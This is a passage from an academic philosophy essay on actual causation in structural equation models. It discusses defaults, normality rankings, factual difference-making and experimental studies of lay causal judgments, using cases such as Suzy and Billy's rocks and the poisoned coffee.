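None of these rules excludes every pair of isomorphic models that receive different causal verdicts. Evident Mediation, for example, allows such a pair for the railway switch and Suzy's throw. Suppose that if Suzy and Billy had both thrown, their rocks would have landed together. If we start with the switch (X) and the train's arrival (Z), the rule lets us add the right track (Y) and stop. It doesn't require the left track once the right track is included, and it doesn't require the train's approach because that does not depend on the switch. If we start with Suzy's throw (X) and the shattering (Z), the rule lets us add Billy's throw (Y) and stop. It doesn't require the flight of Suzy's rock once Billy's throw is included, and it doesn't require Billy's readiness because that does not depend on Suzy's throw. Both models have the equations Y = 1 − X and Z = max(X, Y), with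 the same actual values. The three main tests count both the switch and the throw as causes, but many people deny that the switch is one.

Adding variables to the model, such as the train's approach and Billy's readiness, can distinguish these stories, but McDonald's rule does not require them. Gallow and Beckers restrict how verdicts may vary between models of one situation, but two different situations can still have the same model. In a later paper, McDonald writes that a complete and precise account of aptness "doesn't seem forthcoming".

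Halpern's theorem about the loaded gun covers only the difference between two versions of one definition, so it doesn't show that enough variables can always be found. Halpern points out that there is no similar theorem for normality, and that in some cases no number of added variables may be able to replace it. To guarantee that a rule that ignores verdicts will succeed, someone would have to prove that people's causal judgments never differ between situations that are alike in every respect the rule mentions. Nobody has proved this, and if the two stories about the lamp can describe a single circuit, no rule about the circuit's events could distinguish them.

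## Marking some values as defaults

If no rule about variables separates every pair, one can keep the equations and mark each variable's default, the value it has when nothing happens. By default, a neuron doesn't fire, a window is intact, and a cup of coffee contains neither poison nor antidote. Any other value is deviant. Relabelling can swap 0 and 1, but it can't turn a default value into a deviant one, so two models now match only if their defaults match too. The coffee and window models don't match, because X = 1 is the default when it means that the assassin adds no poison but deviant when it means that Suzy throws.

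In the strongest version of this response, the modeler fixes the defaults before anyone asks about causes and keeps them the same for every causal question. This version also includes the concession that defaults work only in a model with suitable variables.

### Hall's reductions

The wide route test let us imagine a poisoning that never took place. Hall's theory of 2007 allows only versions of events in which *less* happened than actually did. To find out whether C caused E:

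1. Keep C as it was. Choose some of the other variables that nothing in the model influences, and move them from deviant values to their defaults.
2. Let the equations settle everything else.
3. Discard the result if any variable has a value that is neither its actual value nor its default.
4. In each version that remains, change C, let everything respond, and see whether E changes.

The versions that remain after step 3 are called reductions, and what actually happened counts as one of them. C caused E if E depends on C in at least one reduction.

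When the two rocks land together, we may set Suzy's variable to its default, not throwing. The window still shatters, but whether it does now depends on Billy's throw, so his throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is hers. In the coffee case, the assassin's variable is already at its default, so there is nothing to reset. The king lives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause of his survival. The test gives the popular verdict in both cases using the three-variable model, without a variable for neutralisation.

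It also makes the assassin's restraint a cause of the king's survival, because without the antidote his life depends on her holding back. Allowing only deviant values as causes would block this result, but the gardener's failure to water the flowers is also a default, so it would no longer count as a cause of their death.

Hall's test succeeds most clearly on his seven-neuron pair. In the backup network, if we put F to rest, D stays silent, B, G and E fire as before, and E now depends on C. In the short circuit, F is already at rest, and putting A to rest would silence E, leaving no firing for C to have caused. The only useful version is therefore the actual events, in which E fires whether or not C does. The all-routes test gave the wrong verdict here because it let us make F fire, which Hall's test does not allow. Unlike Hitchcock's rule, Hall's test gives the wanted verdict with silence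 as every neuron's default, including E's.

The railway comes out well too. Suppose the defaults are that no train approaches, the tracks are clear, the air is steady and Billy is not standing ready. The four models that fitted both the switch and Suzy's throw then give these verdicts:

| Conditions listed | The switch | Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Train approaches, or shutter open | Not a cause | Not a cause |
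| Right track clear, or Billy ready | Not a cause | Cause |
| Both tracks clear, or air steady and Billy ready | Not a cause | Cause |

In the last two rows, both stories have the same equations and actual values and differ only in their defaults. We may send Billy home, because his being ready departs from the default, but we may not block the right track, because it is clear by default.

### What the test misses

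The first two rows show the test's weakness, which is that it counts Suzy's throw as a cause only if the model includes a variable for Billy's readiness. In the three-variable model of early preemption, Y = 1 − X and Z = max(X, Y), and nothing in the model influences X. We have to keep Suzy's throw, which leaves nothing else to take away, and the window shatters whether or not she throws.

Late preemption also needs an extra variable. If the model includes only the two throws and the shattering, both throws are deviant, and Billy's late throw passes the test just as it does when the rocks land together. Adding a variable for whether his rock hits the window fixes this. Removing Suzy's throw would then make his rock hit, which it neither did nor does by default, so we discard that version.

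Even the variable for readiness helps only if readiness is deviant, and many people would say that nothing is happening when Billy stands by a window with a rock in his hand. A defender could instead use a variable for Billy's picking up the rock, which is clearly an event, but someone who didn't already know which verdict the test should give might not think of it.

The table's verdict on the railway case also depends on why the right track is clear. Suppose a workman cleared a fallen tree from it that morning, and let G be 1 if he did. The equations are the same, but clearing a tree is a departure from the default, so we may set G to 0. The tree then blocks the right track, and the train arrives only because the switch points left. The switch now counts as a cause of the arrival because of work on a track the train never used. I doubt that anyone who denied that the switch was a cause would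 change their mind on hearing about the workman.

Hitchcock gives six counterexamples to Hall's theory, and it is not hard to add another. Billy's dog barks whenever Billy is not standing ready at the window. He is there, so the dog is quiet, which is its default. To show that the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, we have to suppose that Billy is not at the window, but then the dog barks. Barking is neither what the dog did nor its default, so we discard the only version of the case that would have made her throw a cause. The obvious repair is to apply step 3 only to variables on routes from C to E. The test then resembles the all-routes test, except that we may move other variables only towards their defaults. This repair solves the problem with the dog, but the workman example remains a counterexample.

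### Following the deviant values

Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, uses defaults in another way, to decide which consequences of an event we have to take into account together. In one of the examples, Aunt Em sees a tornado coming and runs to the storm cellar. The tornado destroys her house, and she survives. She seems to have survived in spite of the tornado, not because of it. Yet if X is the tornado, F her being in the cellar, Y the house remaining intact and Z her survival, then

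F = X
Y = 1 − X
Z = max(F, Y)

which are the equations for Suzy's throw, her rock in flight, Billy's throw and the shattering. The actual values match too.

On Gallow's theory, we build a process outwards from the candidate cause, deciding about each variable's inputs before the variable itself. A variable *can* join the process if changing all of its inputs that have already joined, and no others, would change its value. If the change would take it from a more deviant value to a more default one, it *must* join. Otherwise it is optional, but once we include an optional variable, we must include every variable further on that can join, until the process has narrowed to a single variable again. The candidate is a cause of any outcome that can join, provided the process contains no unneeded starting points.

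If there had been no tornado, Aunt Em would not have been in the cellar and her house would still be standing. Being in the cellar and losing a house are both departures from a default, so both must join. If we change both, so that she is outside the cellar and her house is intact, she still survives. Her survival therefore cannot join, and the tornado did not cause it.

The process that starts with Suzy's throw must include her rock. Billy's not throwing is a default, so we may leave it out of the process. If we take away her rock while he still does not throw, the window doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. The model does not need a variable for Billy's readiness here, which is an advantage over Hall's test.

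The same rules cover a case in which an antidote neutralises a first dose of poison, a second assassin responds by adding more, and the victim dies. Hitchcock's rule could not take into account that the first dose was already in the cup. Gallow's rules can, because poison already in a cup stays active if nobody interferes. Neutralising it is therefore a departure from the default and must be included in the process, along with the second dose. Without the antidote, the first dose would have stayed active, there would have been no second dose, and the victim would still have died, so the antidote did not cause the death.

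The theory handles the bodyguard whose antidote meets no poison less well. It implies that if an outcome depends on a set of events taken together, some part of that set is a cause. The king's survival depends on the restraint and the antidote together but on neither alone, so the pair is a cause and the antidote is part of it. The two rocks get the same verdict. The antidote is still part of a cause when the neutralisation variable is added. Since the assassin's restraint is a default, a process that starts from it must include everything that can join, and neutralisation can, because it would have taken place if she had added poison. The king would then have survived, so her restraint is not a cause by itself, and the smallest set that counts as a cause is still the pair. When Billy's rock arrives late, his throw is not part of any cause, since Suzy's throw is deviant and we may leave out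 whether his rock hits. Gallow's rules thus separate Suzy from the assassin who holds back, which the neutralisation variable could not do, but they still count the antidote as part of a cause.

In the railway example, as under Gallow's earlier rule, the verdict depends on whether the model includes the position of the switch. The engineer's pull on the lever is a cause of the train's arrival if the tracks respond to it directly, but not if the switch's position comes in between.

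Defaults alone did not settle how to trace such processes. In another of Gallow's cases, two players win a million dollars if their switches match, and an explosion burns the money if the switches don't match. The switches start out mismatched. Fozzie Bear flips his to match, and Crazy Harry, who wants the explosion, flips his in response. Gallow's 2021 theory allowed a chain from Fozzie's flip through Harry's to the fire, since each step is a deviant event. But the money would have burned if neither had flipped his switch, and it sounds wrong to blame Fozzie. The newer theory avoids blaming him by requiring the fire to depend on both flips taken together.

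### Ranking whole possibilities

Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, sets out how Halpern and Hitchcock's rankings of whole possibilities enter the definition of causation. A ranking function gives every possible world a whole number, with 0 for the most normal worlds and higher numbers for less normal ones. A partial description, such as "neither child throws", takes the rank of the most normal world that fits it. The definition of causation adds one clause to the repaired wide test. To show that E depends on C, we give C and perhaps some off-route variables non-actual values. The added clause requires the rank of those values to be no higher than the rank of what actually happened.

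Suppose each throw adds 1 to a world's rank. The actual world, with two throws, has rank 2, and a world with no throws has rank 0, so we may imagine the world without throws, and both throws count as causes. In the coffee case, suppose a poisoning adds 2 and a missing antidote adds 1, since this bodyguard adds antidote every morning. The actual world has rank 0. To show that the king's life depends on the antidote, we would need a world with poison and no antidote, but that world has rank 3, so we may not use it. We would need the same world to show that his life depends on the assassin's restraint, so neither counts as a cause. This result fits the thought that the king was never in danger, and neither Hall's test nor Gallow's rules produce it.

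Defaults also distinguish the gardener from the queen, because the actual world is less normal than one where the gardener waters the flowers but more normal than one where the queen does. *Graded Causation and Defaults* compares causes by the most normal world that shows the outcome depending on each. This makes causation a matter of degree, so "the" cause of an outcome is the best of several.

The equations seem to limit how we can rank worlds by typicality. Huber points out that no fire is more typical than a fire, but if lightning is enough to start a fire, lightning with a fire is more typical than lightning without one. In general, worlds that violate an equation seem less typical than worlds that obey them all. On this assumption, as on Halpern's similar one about added variables, Suzy's throw is not a cause in the three-variable model of early preemption, because a world without throws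 violates Billy's equation. If we add a variable for Billy's readiness, we can imagine that he was not ready and neither child threw, which violates no equation. So on this view of normality, as on Hall's theory, Suzy's throw is a cause only if the model includes Billy's readiness.

The extra clause is too strict in another way. Suppose the gardener waters the flowers every day of the hot week, as he is supposed to, and they live. They would have died if he had neglected them, but neglecting them is less normal than watering them, so the clause implies that his watering did not cause their survival. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the verdict does not come from a missing variable. If we dropped the clause and used normality only to compare causes, his watering would count as a low-grade cause. But so would the antidote in the clean cup, and the theory would no longer explain why people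 deny outright that the antidote saved the king.

### Kinds of default

These theories use "default" for several things. For a neuron, it means the state the neuron stays in unless something acts on it. Gallow offers some signs that a value is a default. It probably is one if we would naturally describe it by saying that nothing happened, or if it is a state that would persist if left alone. Another sign is what we imagine when we suppose that an event did not happen. If we suppose that a chef did not poison the president's meal, we imagine an ordinary meal, not the chef shooting the president. If we try to suppose that a man standing about doing nothing is *not* doing so, no particular alternative comes to mind, which suggests that doing nothing is the default. The signs allow for degrees. For the chef, standing about is more of a default than cooking a normal meal, which is more of a default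 than cooking a poisoned one.

Halpern and Hitchcock include a wider range of norms. Some are statistical, such as what most birds do. Others are prescriptive, such as moral rules, laws and a company's policy of requiring a doctor's note for every absence. Norms of proper functioning specify how things like hearts and car engines are supposed to work, and violating one, as a broken engine does, is not a moral failing. Halpern and Hitchcock think that people use one kind of norm as a substitute for another, because reasoning from a script about how people ought to behave is easier than keeping statistics.

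The difference matters to a realist about causation, who can accept as defaults the states that persist when nothing acts on them, since these belong to physics or biology. Even frequencies require someone to choose the population in which to count. Duties, laws and company policies depend on people, so if these norms helped determine what causes what, causation would depend on people too.

A realist who accepts only physical defaults has to give up the distinction between the gardener and the queen. Not watering the flowers is doing nothing in either case, so both variables are at their defaults, and the flowers' death depends on each. Hall's test counts both omissions as causes, and so does Gallow's theory, because it treats dependence alone as enough for causation. Physical defaults help with neurons, tornadoes and tracks, but only a norm about who ought to water the flowers, or who usually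 does, distinguishes the gardener from the queen.

Physical defaults also depend on context, which Hall illustrated with a rock in a sealed room. One way to spell out the example is to ask two questions about the same rock, lying in a corner. If we ask why it is in the corner and not by the door, the default is that it stays where it was, and any movement is a departure. If we ask why the room is not empty, the natural default is an empty room, and the rock's presence is the departure.

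The same problem arises for the king. Staying alive is his default over the time it takes to drink a cup of coffee, but not over two months, since he will die if nobody feeds him. Gallow suggests in a footnote that defaults may have to be relative to the values of other variables, so if we take it as given that your food is poisoned, your death may be the inertial outcome. That would help with the case of the two bodyguards who each add antidote to poisoned coffee. With the poison taken as given, survival departs from the default, and Hitchcock's rule no longer implies that they didn't save the king. But this approach requires a decision about which facts to take as given.

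### Bias, clarity and free choices

The examples above support Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults are unclear. Whether Billy's standing ready is a default is uncertain, and the verdict on Suzy under Hall's test depends on the answer. Gallow offers the signs only as a rough guide and accepts that no theory of this kind is complete without an independent account of which values are defaults. The complaint is weaker for neuron diagrams, where silence is the resting state by convention. These are also the cases where missing variables were hardest to find.

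Some theories leave more freedom than others to pick convenient defaults. For a model with three variables that each take two values, there are eight ways to mark one value of each as its default. The same variables describe eight possible worlds, which can be ranked in 545,835 ways if ties are allowed. Suppose nothing in the model influences two of the variables, as in the models of the coffee and the window. If every world that obeys the equations must rank above every world that breaks one, 5,625 rankings remain. Nobody proposes to choose among these at random, but it is much easier to fit a verdict after the fact with a theory that ranks whole worlds than with one that marks each variable once. The freedom to choose defaults should be compared with the freedom to choose variables, where Blanchard and Schaffer's own rules are vague or, as Fischer argued, rely on similar judgments. Both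 sides need to constrain a free choice, and marking each variable's default in advance is one of the stricter ways to do so.

Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, raises a related difficulty for normality rankings, which is that they predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm. For example, in a town where most drivers break the speed limit, speeding is statistically normal but legally abnormal, so the two norms support opposite verdicts. But if a driver speeds and hits a wall that she would have missed at the legal speed, nobody hesitates to say that speeding caused the crash. Nappo concludes that no theory of this kind can be a complete account of actual causation, though causal models remain useful for representing what depends on what.

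Blanchard and Schaffer's charge of bias is most serious for moral and social norms. If people call an action a cause partly because they disapprove of it, a good theory might explain that tendency without building it into causation, just as a theory of length does not include optical illusions. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of how sliding between norms can mislead. Schools once made left-handed children write with their right hands, apparently because what most people did had come to seem correct. The usual reply to the charge is that a bias should weaken when people notice it, yet people who are told that the queen could also have watered the flowers still don't blame her equally. This reply is only partly convincing, because some illusions also persist after we know about them. The charge hardly applies to physical defaults, such as those for neurons, because disapproval plays no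 part in them.

Huber considers a different worry, that a theory with defaults needs two separate kinds of fact about what could have happened. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves call causation on their view doubly "subjective", since it is relative to both the choice of variables and the choice of defaults. Huber proposes to replace the two kinds of fact with one objective ranking of possible worlds, which would cover both normality and counterfactuals. Its constraints make precise Lewis's rules for judging which worlds are closest to ours, which put avoiding large violations of law first and matching particular facts second. Worlds that break the equations rank as more remote, and the counterfactuals that the equations encoded follow from the ranking. The ranking would suit inertial states and laws of nature better than duties, because neither the laws of nature nor a close match with actual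 facts makes a world where the queen waters the flowers more remote than one where the gardener does.

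## The form of equations and the verdicts of ordinary people

The argument from identical structure depends on people judging structurally identical cases differently, and for the king, the train and the neurons those judgments come almost entirely from philosophers. Psychologists have tested some related cases on people with no training in philosophy. The results are clear when one rock arrives before the other and less clear when the rocks arrive together. Only one experiment closely resembles the switch cases, and it used pinball flippers. No known experiment tests lay judgments about an antidote in a clean cup, bogus antidote or any other short circuit.

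### Rocks, shots and a baseball

*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) reviews the early experiments. In one, Walsh and Sloman described two people who throw rocks at a bottle, and the vast majority of participants named only the person whose rock arrived first as the cause. *Cause and Burn* lists studies by Shultz and by Mandel with similar results.

In Mandel's story, one assassin gives the victim a lethal dose of poison, and a second runs the victim's car off the road before the poison works. Participants named the crash as a cause more often than the poison. But when Mandel asked how the death might have been avoided, they undid the crash no more often than the poison. Their causal judgments followed what actually killed the victim and could not have been predicted from the alternatives that came to mind.

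Opinion is less settled when both rocks hit at once. Chang found middling ratings for each throw, which could mean that most people half agreed it was a cause or that they split into two camps. Spellman and Kincannon got a stronger result with two people who shoot a common enemy at the same moment. In one version either shot would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Participants counted the shooters as causes in both versions, but gave them higher causal ratings and longer sentences when either shot would have been enough, which is the opposite of what the "but for" test predicts. Stories about physical forces, such as lightning and a forest fire, gave parallel results, so anger at the shooters can't be the whole explanation. Lay opinion therefore gives some support to the verdict that Billy's simultaneous throw was a cause, though how much depends on the experiment.

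Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, comes closest to testing ordinary people's judgments about isomorphic pairs. Northcott gave each of several stories to about 40 people. In each story, one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Participants rated their agreement that the first event was a cause, or a preventer, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

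| Story | What happened | The backup | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | The first of two meteorites shatters a window | The second meteorite, just behind it | 2.24 |
| Soccer | Thunder ends a match that John is winning easily, and the rules make him the winner | John would soon have won anyway | 4.62 |
| War | A small country invades a large one that is about to attack it | The large country's invasion | 5.02 |
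| Hotel coupon | Fred returns an unused coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who gets a free drink | The receptionist's other coupons | 5.59 |
| Baseball | A fielder catches a ball that is travelling in the direction of the moon | Gravity | 5.80 |

Every mean differs significantly from the neutral score of 4. People agreed that the meteorite shattered the window and disagreed with the other four claims, although Northcott considers the stories identical in every respect that theories of causation treat as relevant.

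Writing out the equations for the baseball confirms the match with the meteorites. Let X be 1 if the fielder catches the ball, G be 1 if gravity acts as usual, N be 1 if the ball falls to the ground by itself, and Z be 1 if it never reaches the moon. Then

N = min(1 − X, G)
Z = max(X, N)

with X = 1, G = 1, N = 0 and Z = 1. These are the equations and values for late preemption, including the variable for Billy's rock hitting the window. The catch corresponds to Suzy's throw, so the strict test implies that the fielder kept the ball from reaching the moon. Few philosophers would accept this either, for the same reason that they deny that the antidote saved the king. The moon was never at risk.

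One candidate for a missing variable, by analogy with neutralisation, is whether the fielder stops a ball that is on course for the moon. But neutralisation is a chemical reaction, whereas stopping such a ball is hard to separate from catching it when there is no gravity. It is easier to dismiss a world without gravity as too remote to consider. The model then needs no variable for gravity, the ball misses the moon whatever the fielder does, and the catch prevents nothing. A theory that ranks possibilities by normality would exclude that world for much the same reason.

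The other stories are weaker evidence for the argument. Little's invasion is arguably part of the war, in which case the two are not distinct events and no accurate model contains both. Fred's coupon works much like a railway switch, since it determines which coupon the new guest uses, not whether there is one. Northcott also worded the questions differently, asking whether the meteorite *caused* the shattering, whether the coupon *enabled* the drink and whether the catch *prevented* the ball from reaching the moon.

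Northcott instead concludes that causation is simply dependence. On that theory, none of the five events is a cause, so four of the five lay verdicts are right. Northcott attributes the other verdict, on the meteorite, to how the story frames the alternatives. One practical attraction of the theory is its connection to controlled experiments, which test what changes when one factor changes and everything else stays the same. Definitions that accommodate every intuition lose that connection to intervention.

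### A switch made of flippers

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, tested a setup much like a railway switch. In their video game, a flipper at the top sends a falling ball left or right, where it meets a second flipper that points towards a bucket or away from it. The player wins if the ball lands in a bucket. Each of 357 people watched eight rounds in which the player won, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the player had won because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did.

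When the ball goes right, the top flipper corresponds to the engineer's switch, and the left flipper, which the ball never touches, corresponds to the unused track. If the left flipper points towards a bucket, the player would also have won if the ball had gone left. If it points away, the player would have lost, just as the train would not have arrived if it had been sent down a track blocked by a fallen tree.

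The mean rating was 7.11 when the left flipper pointed away and 4.95 when it pointed towards a bucket, so the state of an unused path did affect people's judgments. But 4.95 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. Philosophers report that many people deny that a switch causes the arrival, whereas these participants, on average, neither denied nor accepted it. The experiment also included no backup case like Suzy's, so it can't show whether the same people would rate a thrower who has a backup higher than a switch.

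The flippers swung back and forth before settling, and their colours showed which way each one usually pointed. People rated the top flipper slightly lower when the flipper that the ball never reached *usually* pointed towards a bucket (5.91 against 6.10). When that other flipper actually pointed away, they rated the top flipper slightly higher if its own position was unusual (7.24 against 6.98). When the other flipper actually pointed towards a bucket, it made no difference whether the top flipper's position was unusual.

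### Contact and purpose

Theories on which a cause must pass something to its effect, such as force or energy, have trouble accounting for the flipper that the ball never touched. Lombrozo argues that people use both dependence and physical transmission, and that how they think about an event determines the weight they give each. In two sets of experiments, Lombrozo varied whether participants thought of events in terms of purposes or mechanisms. Participants thinking about purposes relied on dependence and largely ignored physical connection, while those thinking about mechanisms took both into account.

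The difference shows up in double prevention, where one event stops something that would have stopped the outcome. A gunman fires at a target and a bodyguard rushes to intercept the bullet, but a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard and the target dies. Let F be 1 if the gunman fires, T be 1 if the bystander trips the bodyguard, and D be 1 if the target dies. The target dies only if both events happen, so D = min(F, T), and here all three variables are 1. Swapping the gunman and the bystander leaves this model unchanged, as swapping the gardener and the queen did.

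Here, adding a missing variable does separate them. If I is 1 when the bodyguard intercepts the bullet, then I = min(F, 1 − T) and D = min(F, 1 − I). In this model, the gunman affects the death both directly and through the bodyguard, while the bystander affects it only through the bodyguard.

Ordinary people's judgments about double prevention have varied across studies. Walsh and Sloman found that most people did not think someone who removed a barrier caused what followed, although in their stories a second person was also trying to remove it. Chang asked about a person who removes a barrier in front of a train, which then knocks over a house of cards, and got mean ratings above 6 on a 7-point scale. In the four main experiments of *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (2022), Henne and O'Neill confirmed that people rate the two kinds of contributor differently even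 though the outcome depends on each. They found that differences in which alternatives people imagine can explain this without appeal to contact.

If Lombrozo is right, the same trip should seem more of a cause when the bystander means to help the gunman. The equations linking the trip to the death would stay the same, even if the bystander's intention were added as a variable, I, upstream of the trip.

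### Permission

Knobe and Fraser tested how a norm affects causal judgments in a model with the same symmetry as the gardener's. In their scenario, a computer crashes because two people log on at once, and only one of them has permission. The crash requires both logins, so its equation takes the smaller of two values, and the two people are interchangeable in it. Participants judged the person without permission more causally responsible.

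One person's violation also affects causal judgments about someone else. Kominsky, in *Causal Superseding*, reports four experiments in which an agent seemed less of a cause of an outcome when another agent had violated a norm. Henne (2021) reports four experiments that used videos and asked about outcomes that had yet to happen, and people still picked the norm-violating factor as the cause more often. Participants in such studies might be assigning blame and calling it causation, but if this is a bias, as Blanchard and Schaffer hold, it appears even before there is any harm to blame someone for.

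These results support the argument from identical structure less than they first appear to. Quillien and Lucas distinguish *categorical* judgments, which separate causes from non-causes, from *causal selection*, which ranks the causes. Someone who says that lightning and not oxygen caused a fire may still think that oxygen had some causal influence. Likewise, participants can hold the unauthorised user more responsible and still count both users as causes. If they do, a test that only sorts events into causes and non-causes would not have misclassified either one.

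The best evidence that norms affect categorical judgments is Henne and colleagues' experiment on the unoiled machine, where far more people called the woman's omission a cause if she was the official backup. Her role seems to affect whether people count the omission as a cause at all, but a participant asked about only one omission may still answer "no" because a better candidate for the cause comes to mind.

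### Two purple balls and an orange one

Another of Quillien and Lucas's experiments shows that probability alone can separate two events with matching places in a model. A player draws one ball from each of three boxes, and wins by getting at least one purple ball and one orange ball. The first box has purple balls among black ones, but only 5% are purple. In the second, 90% are purple. In the third, 95% are orange. Let A, B and C be 1 if the player draws a coloured ball from the first, second and third box. Then

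Win = min(max(A, B), C)

The experiment had 545 participants in two groups. One group saw a player draw coloured balls from all three boxes and rated, from 1 to 9, how much each draw caused the win.

| Draw | Chance of a coloured ball | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| A, purple | 5% | 4.11 |
| B, purple | 90% | 6.17 |
| C, orange | 95% | 7.44 |

Swapping A and B leaves the equation and the actual values the same, yet people rated B two points higher. The higher rating went to the more usual of the two purple draws, the reverse of what happened with the unauthorised user. Halpern and Hitchcock's method of grading causes ranks A and B equally, because the most normal possibility that shows the win depending on A is also the most normal one that shows it depending on B, namely a round in which neither purple ball is drawn.

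Quillien and Lucas explain the ratings by supposing that people imagine many alternative rounds, mostly ones that are likely and similar to the actual round, and rate a draw by how strongly it correlates with winning across them. With two purple balls in hand, nearly every similar round still contains at least one, so winning depends mostly on the orange ball. The other group of participants saw a round in which the second box gave a black ball. In similar rounds, winning then usually depends on the rare purple ball, and people rated it higher than the orange one (7.57 versus 6.95).

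A rival model combines how necessary a draw was on this occasion with how reliably such a draw leads to a win in general. On these data, its predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.98, against 0.80 for Quillien and Lucas's model, which did better in their flipper experiment. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces another model, the Exogenous Sampler, which performed as well as the leading ones in a test that used both counterfactual and causal judgments. Several calculations can therefore produce much the same ratings, so a good fit is only weak evidence about which of them people carry out.

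### The same rule written twice

The rule of the game can also contain inner variables. On one version, the player first either gets a purple ball or doesn't, and D records which:

D = max(A, B)
Win = min(D, C)

On the other version, there are two winning combinations, the first box with the third and the second box with the third:

F = min(A, C)
G = min(B, C)
Win = max(F, G)

Both versions give the same result for every possible draw, and neither of the two models of judgment that Quillien and Lucas compared distinguishes between them. But people may reason about the game differently depending on which version they have in mind.

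Andreas and Günther's 2025 definition, *factual difference-making*, is sensitive to how one writes the equations. Like their 2022 definition, it deletes information and checks whether putting C back is enough for E. C is a cause of E if both happened and we can delete some of the recorded values, and perhaps some of the equations, in such a way that

- it is open whether C happened and whether E happened, and restoring any more of the values would settle one or the other;
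- E follows if we fix the remaining values by intervention and then put C back;
- the equations of all variables downstream of C remain;
- every deleted value of a variable that is neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its alternative.

The last condition distinguishes the case of the simultaneous rocks from the case of the coffee without adding a variable. To test Billy's throw, we delete the fact that Suzy threw, which is allowed because throwing is deviant. Whether the bottle shatters is then undetermined until we add Billy's throw, which implies that it does, so his throw is a cause. To leave the king's survival undetermined when we test the antidote, we would have to delete the fact that there was no poison. That fact is a default, so we may not delete it, and the antidote is not a cause.

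The assassin's restraint is less clearly a cause. If adding the antidote is deviant, we may delete it, and the king's survival then depends on the restraint, which counts as a cause. If the king's coffee normally contains the antidote because the bodyguard adds it every day, we may not delete it, and neither person's conduct is a cause.

Beckers objects to the last condition with a pair of examples. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor waits to shoot if the trainee loses her nerve. Later, a trainee surgeon saves the same victim while a supervisor waits to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The equations are the same, and each trainee seems to cause the outcome. But a supervisor who is ready to save a patient violates no norm, so we may not delete that readiness. The definition therefore implies that the surgeon's operation did not cause the patient to survive. A definition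 based on structure alone would give the same verdict for both trainees, which is presumably what people want here.

Andreas and Günther present the definition as an alternative to thinking about what would have happened without the cause. The abstract of a talk on this work, *Factual Difference-Making* (Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, 2024), suggests that causes are perhaps better understood as factual difference-makers than as counterfactual ones. However, Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, proved that a partly counterfactual definition gives the same verdict as theirs in every model. Beckers proved the same for a definition based directly on whether E would still follow without C. Verdicts about cases therefore cannot favour the factual way of thinking over the counterfactual one. Ackermans adds that people find it easy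 to imagine that Suzy did not throw and very hard to imagine an event that neither happens nor fails to happen.

### "Whether or not Suzy throws"

The sensitivity to form comes from the condition about downstream variables. Andreas and Günther count one variable as feeding into another if it *appears* in the other's equation, even if it makes no difference to the other's value. Beckers points out that adding the empty clause "C or not C" to every equation would place every variable downstream of C.

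A small addition to the rock-throwing example shows how this can change a verdict. Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit at the same time, and Billy throws if and only if he is at home, where he normally is. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we remove the equation for Billy's throw and the fact that he throws, but keep the fact that he is at home. It is then open whether the shattering occurs. Since the shattering follows from Suzy's throw, her throw is a cause.

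Billy's equation can also be written as "Billy throws if he is at home, whether or not Suzy throws", which is true in exactly the same circumstances. But Suzy's throw now appears in the equation, so Billy's throw is downstream of hers and we have to keep his equation. The only way to leave the shattering undetermined is to delete the fact that Billy is at home. Being at home is his normal state, so we may not delete it, and therefore Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

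A verdict should not depend on whether an equation contains an empty clause. Beckers proposes using Halpern's rule, under which one variable feeds into another only if changing the first can sometimes change the second. The empty clause then has no effect. The two versions of the game would still differ under Halpern's rule, because the second version lacks the variable D. So one can reject the sensitivity to empty clauses and still ask which inner variables people use.

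Factual difference-making does not by itself distinguish the two versions of the game, which would take a theory that grades causes. If drawing any coloured ball counts as deviant, all three draws are causes in both versions. If 90% is high enough to make purple the default for the second box, the rare purple ball from the first box is no longer a cause in either version, which at least fits the fact that people rated it lowest.

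### Two experiments on inner variables

Kominsky and Phillips proposed a graded version of factual difference-making in 2025. *Using Graded Factual Difference-Making to query people's internal causal variables* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments that tested the proposal on the game. For the version of the game with a single inner variable, the proposal predicts the order that Quillien and Lucas found, with A lowest, then B, then C. For the version with two winning combinations, it predicts that B ranks above both A and C.

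The first experiment varied the colours of the balls to induce the two ways of thinking. In one condition, the first two boxes both contained purple balls and the third contained orange ones, which should encourage people to think in terms of "a purple ball". In the other, the coloured balls were brown, blue and pink, so those in the first two boxes did not match. All 200 participants saw both conditions.

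Colour had some effect. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two statistical models, was 211 in favour of including the colour condition. But the ratings did not follow the predicted pattern, and the 95% intervals for each ball overlapped between the two conditions.

The second experiment replaced the boxes with short stories about everyday events, whose wording suggested one structure or the other. Each of the 80 participants read only one kind of wording. They first chose the causes from five candidates and then ranked the ones they had chosen, which kept categorical judgments apart from causal selection. This time the Bayes factor was 0.16, so the data were about six times as probable under a model without the manipulation as under one with it. Among participants who ranked the normality of the events as the experimenters expected, the Bayes factor was 5.36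 in favour of the manipulation, but the order of the causes again differed from the prediction. This subgroup result deserves less weight, because people ranked normality after they had ranked the causes, and the first ranking may have influenced the second.

The experiments give some reason to think that people's causal judgments depend on more than which combinations of draws win. Matching colours may lead people to form a variable for "a purple ball", as the abstract suggests. They may also just make the rule easier to remember, since "one purple and one orange" is simpler than "pink, together with brown or blue". The prediction may have failed because the colours did not produce the inner variables that the experimenters intended, or because they did and the graded theory is wrong about what follows from them. The ratings are the only evidence about the inner variables, so we can't use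 them to tell which explanation is right.

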